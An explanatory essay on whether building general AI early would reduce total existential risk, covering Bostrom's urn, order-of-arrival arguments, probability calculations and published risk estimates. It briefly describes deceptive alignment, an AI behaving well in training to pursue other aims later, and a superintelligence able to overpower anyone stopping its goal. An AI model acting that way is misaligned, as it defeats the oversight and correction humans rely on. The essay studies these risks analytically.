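# Would building general AI early reduce total existential risk?

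## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Since the late 1990s, a small number of philosophers, futurists and AI researchers have argued that humanity would be safer if it built advanced artificial intelligence before certain other powerful technologies, with self-replicating nanomachines as the usual example. They accept that AI is dangerous, but argue that humanity will have to face that danger eventually anyway, and that succeeding with AI would make the later dangers easier to survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the whole argument in one paragraph of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003).

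### The terms

An existential risk is the chance of an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Examples of such events are an engineered plague with no survivors and a permanent worldwide tyranny. Total existential risk is the probability that any such event ever happens, from any cause. Defenders of early AI claim that building it early would raise the risk over the next ten years but lower the total.

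Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. A single program could keep accounts, plan a chemistry experiment and draft a contract about as well as the people who do those things for a living. A superintelligence is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and Bostrom included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. By his definition, the chess computer Deep Blue is not a superintelligence because it is smart only at chess. The scientific community doesn't qualify either, despite its achievements, because it is not unified enough to count as one intellect. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with it.

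An aligned AI reliably acts as its developers or humanity intend. Bostrom's example of a misaligned one is a superintelligence that, through its programmers' mistake, has making paperclips as its top goal, and turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, raises the concern that advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Writers around 2000 usually used the word "Friendly" instead of "aligned". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the earliest to argue for building AI first, used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for an AI whose designers had made it benevolent.

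A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a given condition. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the example of asteroids. As long as nobody can deflect them, the chance that one of a certain size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, occurs once, during a move from one condition to another, and generally does not grow with the length of the transition. The arrival of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest case. Humanity therefore has a reason to leave a state that carries risk soon, but no general reason to hurry or delay a risky transition.

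The background hazard is the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI. If an aligned superintelligence could bring it close to zero, every year without one would leave humanity exposed to that hazard. Defenders of early AI see an aligned superintelligence as the way to reach existential security, a lasting condition in which total remaining existential risk is low. The EA Forum entry complicates their argument. State risks, which come from staying in an existing condition, are mostly natural, while step risks, which come from moving into a new one, are mostly human-made. Human-made risks are much the larger share, so most existential risk seems to come from steps. This weakens the case for building AI early merely to spend less time in the current state, but not the case for building it before nanotechnology on the grounds that nanotechnology is itself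 a dangerous step.

### The urn and the grenades

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. White balls are beneficial, and most of those drawn so far have been white. Grey balls do moderate harm or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

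Nuclear weapons show what Bostrom means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and partly for that reason only nine states have bombs. Nobody arranged for bombs to be this hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and others would have had the idea anyway. A ban on nuclear physics would have led excluded students to guess at the reason. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, but not all of them.

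Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has by then sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone wants forbidden, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that some people would wreck civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. That threshold is well below existential catastrophe, for which Bostrom sketches a separate version of the hypothesis. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true,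 but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

AI may itself be a black ball, but it may also protect against the others. In *Black Marble*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, gilch names AGI as one candidate among others. The general protection Bostrom discusses is much stronger policing and global governance. He adds a principle of differential technological development, which the forum page *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* reproduces. The principle is to slow down harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. Both parts apply to AI, since it could raise existential risk or reduce the risks from other technologies.

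A harsher version of the picture replaces the balls with hand grenades. The urn holds a fixed number of grenades, any of which may explode, and humanity has to draw them all, one at a time. If one particular grenade does not explode, the person holding it gains the means to make the rest safe. Anyone who had to play would draw that grenade first, even if it were the most likely to explode. Without that grenade, the order would not affect the chance of surviving the whole urn.

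The grenade version assumes a fixed pool of dangerous technologies, whose number and deadliness do not depend on when or in what order humanity encounters them. A grenade is as likely to explode on Friday as on Monday, but the danger from a technology may depend on timing and order. A decade of safety research could change the odds for AI, and AI could itself create new dangerous technologies.

### The premises

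Without the picture, the argument looks like this:

1. Humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later, so it cannot escape the risk of doing so.
2. Other technologies that could cause an existential catastrophe are also on the way.
3. A superintelligence that turned out well would protect humanity against those technologies.
4. None of those technologies would protect humanity against a superintelligence that turned out badly.
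5. Therefore humanity should face AI first.

According to the third and fourth premises, AI would help with the other dangers, but the other dangerous technologies would not make AI safer. If AI and nanotechnology made each other safer to the same degree, this reasoning would give no ground for developing either one first. If the first premise is true, humanity will face the risk from AI whatever it does, so the size of that risk does not affect the comparison. Someone who thinks humanity could permanently avoid building superintelligence must instead weigh the danger of AI against all the dangers it would remove, and that comparison could favor either building it or not.

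Nanotechnology is no longer the only example of the other technologies on the way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists it alongside bioweapons, drone swarms, and technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated yet. But it lists them among the challenges that a burst of AI-driven progress would itself pose, and getting AI first would not let humanity avoid dangers that arrive with AI.

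If the five steps are sound, they support a claim about the order in which technologies should arrive, not a claim that AI should come soon. Humanity could get AI before nanotechnology by hurrying AI, or by holding nanotechnology back and taking as long over AI as it liked. To conclude that AI should come soon, a defender must also show either that nobody can hold the other technologies back or that the background hazard is so high that waiting would add more risk than it removes.

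### Outracing nanotechnology

The earliest versions of the argument were very urgent and focused on dates. The worst feared outcome of molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom, was "grey goo", self-replicating machines that kill everyone on Earth. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the EA Forum, reprints a message that Yudkowsky sent in 1999 to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. He gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of survival. His most realistic date for a self-improving AI that surpassed humans was 2020, but he expected nanotechnological war before 2015. On the most optimistic estimate, his own AI project could succeed in 2006, while the earliest war might come in 2003. Given those numbers, he wrote, he was not picky about what kind of Singularity (the creation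 of smarter-than-human intelligence) he would accept.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned this into a plan. He defined success as the existence of at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as any event that sterilised the Earth and ended intelligent life in the Solar System. He thought AI was the best candidate for achieving success and nanotechnology the most likely cause of failure, and concluded that "we need to outrace nanotechnology". He wanted a "seed AI", a program able to redesign itself to become more intelligent, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He doubted that a private effort would be fast enough, so he proposed an open-source project with an industry around it. He also wanted supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. According to a later note at the head of the document,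 much of it is obsolete, because after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, the plan was for a private team to build the AI.

Nobody built a seed AI by 2010, and no nanotechnological war came by 2015. The absence of a war damages the argument more, because the case for hurrying rested on expecting one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from nanotechnology at 70 per cent or more, and expects the war within about fifteen years, will gamble on almost any AI. If the chance is much lower, the case for hurrying mostly disappears, but the case for building AI before nanotechnology is unchanged.

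The grey goo satire also targets reasoning from expected value. If a friendly AI project had one chance in 10⁴⁰ of saving 10⁵² future lives, the expected gain would be a trillion lives. At 3,000 dollars a life, a figure the post takes from the charity evaluator GiveWell, it would be right to spend 3 quadrillion dollars on the project. The satire is effective against anyone who multiplies an enormous future by an invented probability. It is weaker against the argument about order, which only compares two sequences of the same technologies and doesn't depend on astronomical stakes.

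Bostrom made the argument more calmly in a 2002 paper that the satire quotes. He wrote that early superintelligence was desirable because it would reduce other risks. A superintelligence could advise on policy, and it would make progress in nanotechnology much faster, which would shorten the dangerous interval between the first harmful replicators and the defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence.

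The 2003 paper adds a comparison of the two orders in which superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology could arrive. Bostrom reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will likely develop it eventually, so humanity will probably have to face its risks at some point. A superintelligence could help to reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may avoid the nanotechnology risk and many others, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. He concluded that the overall risk seems lowest with "implementing superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible".

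The two qualifications in that phrase are in tension. If care takes time, "as soon as possible" can only mean as soon as careful work allows, and Bostrom did not say how soon that would be. The rest of the paper stresses the need for care. He expected the first superintelligence to be very powerful, quite possibly without rivals, and able to overcome anyone who tried to stop it from reaching its top goal. Its makers might choose a goal that served only themselves, choose the wrong goal by mistake, or bring about a false utopia in which people had irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

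He also held that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately give up its friendliness, because an agent that wants one thing has no reason to turn itself into an agent that wants another. Much of the argument depends on this claim, because if it is true, humanity has to get through the transition only once and the protection lasts. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that starts out with the wrong goal would keep it, so the effects of a botched transition would last too.

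Yudkowsky (2006) gave the most careful treatment of whether AI or nanotechnology should come first, in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković and published in 2008. He argued that the order should depend on whether each technology would help with the other, and that it hardly matters which is more dangerous. He expected Friendly AI to help considerably with nanotechnology. He could not see how nanotechnology would make AI any friendlier, and he thought it might well make matters worse, since enormously powerful nanocomputers would let people build AI with less understanding of it. He concluded that, all else being equal, Friendly AI should come first. He had little hope of building defensive nanotechnology before the offensive kind, since people had guns centuries before they had bulletproof vests and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

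The chapter partly explains why a defender of building AI first might prefer speeding up AI to slowing down nanotechnology. A small group can speed up a technology it favours, but slowing a dangerous one takes a broad political movement, and stopping it tends to require everyone's cooperation. However, Yudkowsky wanted to accelerate Friendly AI in particular. He counted any technology that only increased computing power as a net loss, because it made AI easier to build without helping to make it Friendly.

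He also granted an exception to the claim that nothing else protects against AI. Successfully enhancing human intelligence would make Friendly AI easier and would also help with other technologies. He was against waiting for enhancement because he did not expect it to arrive in time and thought it had safety problems of its own. The exception still limits the argument, because the asymmetry, though plausible for nanotechnology, does not extend to everything that might come before AI.

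### AI first, but not faster

Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage on the "preferred order of arrival" of new technologies. A *Superintelligence* summary (2020) on the blog Productivity Readers quotes the central part. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would nearly eliminate natural risks, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, either through countermeasures or by spreading humanity into space, where no single disaster could end it. He thought these risks were comparatively small over the relevant period. He saw a larger benefit in reducing many human-made risks, particularly accidents with new technology, because a superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people and better judge when precautions were needed. He preferred superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology because it would lower the risk from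 nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would not lower the risk from superintelligence.

Later in the same chapter he asked whether it is good that computers keep getting faster, and this is a question about dates, since faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner. His answer was that it is probably bad on the impersonal view, the ethical view that counts all possible future lives. (The person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who already exist, is kinder to speed, and Bostrom took it up at length in 2026.)

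*Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives reasons why better hardware could make AI more dangerous. With more hardware, builders need less understanding and can rely more on brute force. More computing power is also available when the right software arrives, so AI is likely to move from human level to superintelligence faster, leaving less time to respond and less hope of limiting how much hardware it can reach. Cheap computing also lets small projects compete, and those are less likely to be careful about safety. Better hardware has benefits too. A faster transition raises the chance that a single power ends up in control, which Bostrom thought had some advantages, and hardware progress made the internet possible, which helped people think together about problems like this one. But he judged existing hardware good enough for that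 kind of collaboration.

The two parts of the chapter are consistent, because one can want superintelligence before nanotechnology without wanting it sooner than necessary. According to the reading-group post, a big reason Bostrom judged faster hardware undesirable was his estimate that the state risk of waiting in a world without AI was low compared with the step risk of AI itself. On that estimate, a year's delay adds little risk and is worthwhile if it even slightly improves the odds of the transition going well. The *Superintelligence* summary calls faster hardware undesirable only if the other existential threats are not great, so a high background hazard could reverse the verdict. In 2003 Bostrom had combined "first" and "as soon as possible" in one recommendation, but by 2014 he treated them separately.

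*Superintelligence 27* reports that Kenzi Amodei disagreed with him and thought his estimate of the other threats was too low. Astronomers can detect something like 10²² stars but have never seen a sign of a civilisation spreading among them. There must therefore be at least one step between the birth of a star and a civilisation that colonises space that almost nothing gets past, known as the Great Filter. If humanity has already passed this step, there is nothing to worry about. If the step is still ahead, humanity will probably fail at it too, and one way of reasoning from the fact that we exist implies that it is much more likely to be ahead.

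A superintelligence that took over and remade the universe would be as visible from a distance as a flourishing alien civilisation, so it is probably not the filter. Something else must be destroying civilisations, very likely something that comes before AI. If so, Bostrom gave far too little weight to the dangers we face while waiting for AI.

Members of the reading group found gaps in this argument. An AI could destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet, so the lack of visible AI in space does not rule it out as the filter. The known risks, even added together, also do not look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation in the universe, which is some reason to think the filter lies in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. Amodei instead concluded that people should worry more about dangers nobody has thought of yet. At most, the argument is a reason to be less sure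 that the background hazard is low, and it does not provide an estimate of that hazard.

The chapter also considers whether it would help to develop whole brain emulation before AI. This means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Emulations might be easier to understand than an artificial design, they would inherit human motives, and the rise to superintelligence might be slower with them. But research towards emulation could produce AI that imitates the brain without being a copy of anyone's, which Bostrom regarded as unsafe. Even if emulations did come first, humanity might face a second transition later, from emulations to AI. He concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect on risk is unclear once the second is counted.

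### Other defenders

According to the grey goo satire, two more writers have used the argument about nanotechnology. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a similar case for friendly AI as a defence against grey goo in a 2006 paper, and his 2010 film *The Singularity Is Near* has a fictional version of the scenario. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", proposed an "AGI Nanny" that would look after people while they developed dangerous technologies. Both men rely chiefly on the premise that a good AI would protect against other risks. To do so as a nanny, the AI would have to know what people were doing and be able to stop them, and Bostrom's account of a vulnerable world suggests that this would take surveillance on a scale no state has managed.

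*A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive*, a LessWrong post, offers a different kind of defence, supporting work that makes AI more capable on the ground that AI is less dangerous than its author used to believe. The author mainly changed their mind about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims afterwards. They had attributed 30 to 60 per cent of the probability of an AI disaster to deceptive alignment, but had come to think it far less likely.

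This argument lowers the estimated step risk of AI and leaves the background hazard unchanged, so it doesn't depend on nanotechnology or on any claim about the order in which technologies arrive. Good evidence that AI systems deceive their trainers would badly weaken it. The same evidence would not defeat Bostrom's 2003 argument, so long as humanity must face AI at some point and would gain nothing by waiting.

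## Does meeting AI first lower the total risk?

The grenade picture can leave the impression that each danger humanity survives is one fewer in the urn, and that it therefore pays to start drawing early. A fixed pool of dangers does not support that conclusion. Suppose that humanity must face every danger in the pool, and that each has its own probability of causing an existential catastrophe, p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, regardless of what happened with the others. Humanity survives the pool only if it survives every danger in it, so its chance of doing so is

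(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

Total existential risk is one minus the product of the chances of surviving each danger. Multiplying those chances in a different order gives the same product, so the order of the dangers makes no difference. The formula doesn't include dates either, so facing the dangers sooner would not change the chance of surviving them all.

### Three dangers in any order

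If AI carried a 10 per cent existential risk, nanotechnology 5 per cent and engineered pathogens 3 per cent (invented figures, not estimates), the chance of surviving all three would be 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97, or 82.9 per cent, leaving a total risk of 17.1 per cent. The total would be the same in all six possible orders of meeting these dangers.

If a thousand civilisations with these odds all meet AI first, 900 survive it, 855 are left after nanotechnology, and about 829 after the pathogens. If they leave AI until last, 950 survive nanotechnology, about 920 are left after the pathogens, and again about 829 after AI.

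Meeting AI first doesn't change the total risk, though it feels like progress because the survivors have less risk ahead of them. A civilisation that has just survived AI faces a further 7.9 per cent risk, compared with 12.7 per cent for one that has just survived nanotechnology. But fewer civilisations survive the first step when it is AI, which exactly cancels the benefit of the lower risk afterwards.

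The order does change when the losses come. Meeting AI first destroys 100 of the thousand civilisations at the first step, while meeting nanotechnology first destroys 50. If the pool of dangers is fixed and other considerations are set aside, anyone who values the years between the steps has a small reason to leave AI, the deadliest danger, until last.

This result doesn't require strict independence. The dangers could have a common cause, such as carelessness that makes a civilisation bad at handling all of them. Suppose half of all civilisations are careful, with risks of 2, 1 and 1 per cent, and half are careless, with risks of 18, 9 and 5 per cent. The averages are still 10, 5 and 3. The total drops to 16.5 per cent because the risks are concentrated in the same civilisations, but it is the same in any order. Order matters only if meeting one danger changes the odds of another, or if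 the odds change with time.

A similar result holds for the speed of progress. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds in a continuous-time model that if risk comes only from making discoveries and rises in proportion to their pace, going faster does not directly change the cumulative risk of getting from one level of technology to another. An exception is when experiments are more dangerous side by side than one after another.

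### Draws that change the urn

Some writers have tried to quantify the risk of drawing from Bostrom's urn. *Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) starts from the point that if the urn contains a black ball, somebody needs to assess the risk of continuing to draw. The EA Forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* uses a toy version of the urn to defend fast and free technological progress against Bostrom's case for surveillance. It suggests about 1 black ball to every 500 million white ones as a reasonable upper bound.

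That sounds reassuring, but the chance of ever drawing a black ball also depends on how many draws are still to come. If every draw is independent and has a 1 in 500 million chance of being black, the chance of at least one black ball in the next n draws is

1 − (1 − 1/500,000,000)ⁿ

This comes to about 10 per cent for 50 million further inventions and about 63 per cent for 500 million. Nobody knows how many inventions remain or what should count as one.

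The figure has two other weaknesses. First, any civilisation that can look back over its inventions must have survived them all, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The post's author concedes that statistics cannot settle whether the urn contains a black ball until someone draws one or the urn is empty. Second, the average invention in such a count is minor, such as a better tin opener, so the ratio is little help in judging a technology that people already have particular reasons to fear.

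The author goes on to reject independent draws as unrealistic, and this objection matters more for AI than the estimate does. If no draw affects any other, no technology can protect against another. But Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that open and close. Cheap nuclear weapons would open one, and a later technology would close it by making it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage from them. If the protective technology had come first, the vulnerability would never have opened. In terms of the urn, each ball drawn can change the colour of those still inside. Medicine is a real example, since a century of advances has made an engineered pandemic less dangerous than it would have been in 1900.

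In the revised toy model, dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or engineered improvements to the immune system might defend against bioterrorism without the strict surveillance of laboratories that Bostrom has in mind. Stronger buildings or more spread-out towns would reduce the harm from nuclear weapons that are easy to make. Even an invention seemingly unrelated to a danger can help, by making people rich enough to pay for safety. One assumption of the model is that a civilisation with every possible technology would be stable, so that only certain orders of discovery are dangerous. It follows that each black ball, or dangerous technology, has an antidote somewhere in the urn.

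The smallest case has two balls, one black and one its antidote. Someone who draws them one at a time, at random, gets the black ball first half the time, but someone who draws both together is safe. The author concludes that humanity should draw many balls at once. In an urn of ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote, the black ball comes out before the antidote in 50 per cent of cases if people draw one at a time, 44 per cent if they draw in pairs, and 28 per cent if they draw five at a time.

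The author also argues that faster research can reduce risk. If a dangerous technology would arrive in ten years and its antidote in thirty, the world is exposed for twenty years, and doubling the pace of all research cuts that to ten. The post's example is technology for altering a planet's atmosphere, which is dangerous until people have settled on several planets.

These results depend on antidotes existing and working as soon as they are discovered. A vaccine discovered in the same year as a pathogen still has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. The author also thinks a ratio of 500 million white balls to one black ball makes a full set of antidotes almost certain, but it is quite possible to have millions of useful inventions and no defence against one particular weapon.

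Even so, the argument for meeting AI first depends on the draws being dependent, since its defenders expect aligned superintelligence to protect against nearly every other danger. But other balls may also protect against the dangers of AI. The post follows Bostrom in counting ideas about coordination, as well as machines, as balls, so a reliable method for aligning AI is a ball too. By the same reasoning, it should be drawn before AI. Speeding up AI and alignment research together would shorten any period in which we have AI but no reliable way to align it, while speeding up AI alone would lengthen that period.

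### Protection against delay

Bostrom's 2003 case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology already relied on superintelligence protecting against the dangers of nanotechnology. Without that protection, humanity would have to survive both, whichever came first. In the example, if a successful AI completely removes the other two dangers, meeting AI first lowers the total risk from 17.1 to 10 per cent, which is the risk from AI alone. If it only halves each of them, the total is 13.6 per cent.

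With full protection, AI removes only the dangers that would come after it, so when it arrives between the other two, the total risk depends on which of them comes first. The total is 12.7 per cent if a civilisation faces the pathogens before AI and avoids the risk from nanotechnology, and 14.5 per cent if it faces nanotechnology before AI and avoids the risk from the pathogens.

The calculations so far assume that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Now suppose that waiting allows researchers to cut the risk from AI from 10 to 2 per cent. Humanity faces nanotechnology and the pathogens without AI's help, and then meets a much safer AI. The total risk is 9.7 per cent, slightly lower than if AI comes first and gives full protection. The table shows these cases and one in which AI is delayed but still arrives before the other two.

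| Case (all figures invented) | Chance of survival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, no protection, no gain from waiting | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 | 17.1% |
| AI first, removes both other dangers | 0.90 | 10.0% |
| AI first, halves both other dangers | 0.90 × 0.975 × 0.985 | 13.6% |
| AI last, after waiting has made it safer | 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 | 9.7% |
| AI waits, becomes safer and still comes first, removes both other dangers | 0.98 | 2.0% |

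The last case is much the best, and in it AI comes first without being rushed. McAleese (2022) makes this point more generally in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He calls speeding up AI so that it precedes other dangerous technologies a "reordering" strategy. Its main problem, he argues, is that it leaves less time to solve alignment, which could cancel the benefit or even raise total risk. Slowing the other technologies instead would avoid this problem.

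This would take much coordination, as McAleese admits, and *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* questions whether governments would do it well. A regulator who cannot tell dangerous research from protective research will hold back both. Laser enrichment of uranium, for example, could be used for both power stations and bombs. A ban on it would probably restrict companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want it for power, far more than it would restrict North Korea. If this is right, the 2 per cent case may be unachievable, and the choice is between building AI early and building it after facing at least some of the other dangers.

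### When does AI first win?

The comparison needs four quantities. Let *a* be AI's risk if humanity faces it now, and *b* its risk if humanity faces it last, after a delay. Let *r* be the combined risk of the other dangers, and *s* the share of *r* that remains after AI has succeeded, so that *s* is 0 with full protection and 1 with none. If AI comes first, humanity survives with probability (1 − a)(1 − sr). If AI comes last, the probability is (1 − r)(1 − b). Meeting AI first is therefore better when

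(1 − a)(1 − sr) > (1 − b)(1 − r)

Dividing both sides by (1 − a)(1 − r) gives a form that is easier to interpret:

(1 − sr) / (1 − r) > (1 − b) / (1 − a)

The left side is the factor by which protection improves the chance of surviving the other dangers, and the right side is the factor by which waiting improves the chance of surviving AI. In the example, *r* is 7.85 per cent. Full protection makes the left side 1.085, and a fall in AI's risk from 10 to 2 per cent makes the right side 1.089, so waiting is slightly better. When all the risks are small, the condition is roughly (1 − s)r > a − b, which means that protection must remove more risk than waiting would. Here protection removes 7.85 percentage points and waiting removes 8.

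By the same formula, if AI eliminates the other dangers, waiting is better only if it brings AI's risk below 2.3 per cent. If AI only halves them, waiting is better if it brings AI's risk below about 6.2 per cent. Someone who expects full protection can therefore reject a delay that would make AI three or four times safer, while someone who expects only partial protection should accept it.

If AI gives no protection, *s* is 1 and the factors for the other dangers cancel. Meeting AI first is then better only if *a* is less than *b*, meaning that AI would become more dangerous with time, however large the other dangers are. If waiting does nothing for AI's safety, *a* equals *b*, and meeting AI first is better whenever it provides any protection, even if AI is by far the deadliest of the three dangers, as in the grenade player's situation. If there is neither protection nor any gain from waiting,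 the two sides are equal, which is the order-invariance result again. The formula has no term for having "used up" a danger. The case for meeting AI first comes entirely from protection, and it is weaker the more waiting would make AI safer.

AI's deadliness matters if waiting can reduce it. If AI's risk in the example were 50 per cent, meeting AI first with full protection would give a total risk of 50 per cent, against 53.9 per cent for meeting it last at the same risk. Meeting AI first would still be safer, but its advantage would shrink from about 7 points to 4, because AI can protect only the civilisations that survive it. Waiting would then be safer if it reduced AI's risk from 50 to 45 per cent. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can accept the grenade argument about order and still have a strong reason to wait, provided that waiting reduces the danger even a little.

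McAleese takes three estimates for this century from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*: 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks, and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks. Treating them as independent, he multiplies the chances of survival and gets a combined risk of about 8 per cent, compared with Ord's 10 per cent for AI. These are close to the invented figures. With full protection from the other risks, waiting would be better only if it cut AI's risk to about 2 per cent.

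Ord's 10 per cent estimate, however, already accounts for the serious effort he expects humanity to put into making AI safe, so it is not an estimate of the risk from an AI built immediately. McAleese guessed that the risk from an AI built in 2022 would be about 50 per cent, but called this guess very uncertain. If he was right, a delay that reduced the risk by 5 percentage points would have been worthwhile even if it meant facing all the other dangers first.

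### What the argument has to assume

To conclude from all this that humanity should build AI early, a defender needs five assumptions.

1. Humanity has to face AI at some point. If it could do without AI for good, it would face only nanotechnology and the pathogens in the example, at a total risk of 7.9 per cent. That is lower than the 10 per cent from meeting AI first with full protection.
2. The other dangers are large, and they would arrive before a delayed AI. Protection against a tiny risk is worth little, and a delayed AI that still came first would offer the same protection as an early one.
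3. Waiting does little to make AI safer, so that *b* is not far below *a*.
4. AI does not add to the other dangers or hasten them. If a successful AI made each of the other two half as dangerous again, meeting it first would raise the total in the example to 20.5 per cent.
5. Success with AI gives lasting protection. If the protection lapsed before nanotechnology and the pathogens arrived, the total would go back to 17.1 per cent.

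None of these has to hold perfectly, since a strong case on one can make up for weakness in another. Complete protection, for instance, would justify building AI early even if waiting made AI somewhat safer. The length of the delay also matters. A delay of a few years might bring useful alignment research and no new weapons, and so add very little risk, while a delay of a century would leave far more time for nanotechnology and engineered pathogens to arrive. Building AI early could therefore be safer than waiting a century but riskier than waiting a few years.

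## How large are the dangers that early AI might spare us?

The case for building general AI early depends on how large the other dangers are. Published estimates of the existential risk from everything other than AI range from less than 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent a century. Humanity has never had an existential catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count, and most of the estimates come from asking informed people for a number.

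### Where the numbers come from

Ord's personal estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are the best known. They cover the next hundred years and include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. He put the total risk at 1 in 6 and the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10. Aird (2020) recorded these figures, along with many older ones, in a public database of existential risk estimates. Ord warned that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird thought even this was surprisingly precise, and suggested in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that people may reasonably be unsure by orders of magnitude.

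Ord reviewed the estimates in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, but gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen, since emissions are well below the worst pathway and scientists now consider extreme warming less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the prospect of growing arsenals and a collapse in funding for arms-control work. He saw no clear direction for pandemic risk, since several Covid vaccines were ready within a year but risky research on pathogens continued much as before.

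Aird's database also includes a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent from all causes, 5 per cent from superintelligent AI and 5 per cent from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology.

The largest forecasting exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions over a year or two, and 80 experts. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money for accuracy and persuasion. Forecasts for distant dates could not be checked in time to pay the winners, so for those the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*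 gives a median chance of extinction by 2100 of 6 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. For extinction from AI alone, Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives 3 per cent for experts and 0.38 per cent for superforecasters.

### From a century to a year

To compare these figures with the cost of a delay, we need a yearly rate. If the risk is the same every year, call it *h*, then the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − h)ᵀ. An estimate *P* for the whole period says that this chance is 1 − P, so

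h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Ord's estimates for the dangers other than AI give a combined risk of 8.7 per cent over a hundred years, calculated by multiplying the chances of surviving each one. This is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of 1 − 0.913^(1/100), or about 0.09 per cent. Dividing 8.7 per cent by 100 gives nearly the same answer because the risk is small.

The table shows each estimate for its whole period, with the yearly rate in brackets. The periods are 92 years for the 2008 survey, 100 for Ord and about 78 for the tournament.

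| Danger | 2008 survey: extinction | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, 2022: extinction | Experts, 2022: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, other than disease | – | 0.01% (0.0001%) | 0.0043% (0.00006%) | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% (0.0005%) | 0.01% (0.0001%) | 0.0018% (0.00002%) | in the engineered figure |
| Nuclear war and terrorism | 1% (0.011%) | 0.1% (0.001%) | 0.074% (0.0009%) | 0.55% (0.007%) |
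| Climate and other environmental damage | – | 0.2% (0.002%) | – | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% (0.022%) | 3.3% (0.034%) | 0.01% (0.0001%) | 1.0% (0.013%) |
| Nanotechnology | 5.5% (0.061%) | part of 2% (0.020%) for "other" dangers | – | – |
| Unforeseen technologies | – | 3.3% (0.034%) | – | – |
| Combined | 8.4% (0.095%) | 8.7% (0.091%) | 0.09% (0.0012%) | 1.6% (0.020%) |

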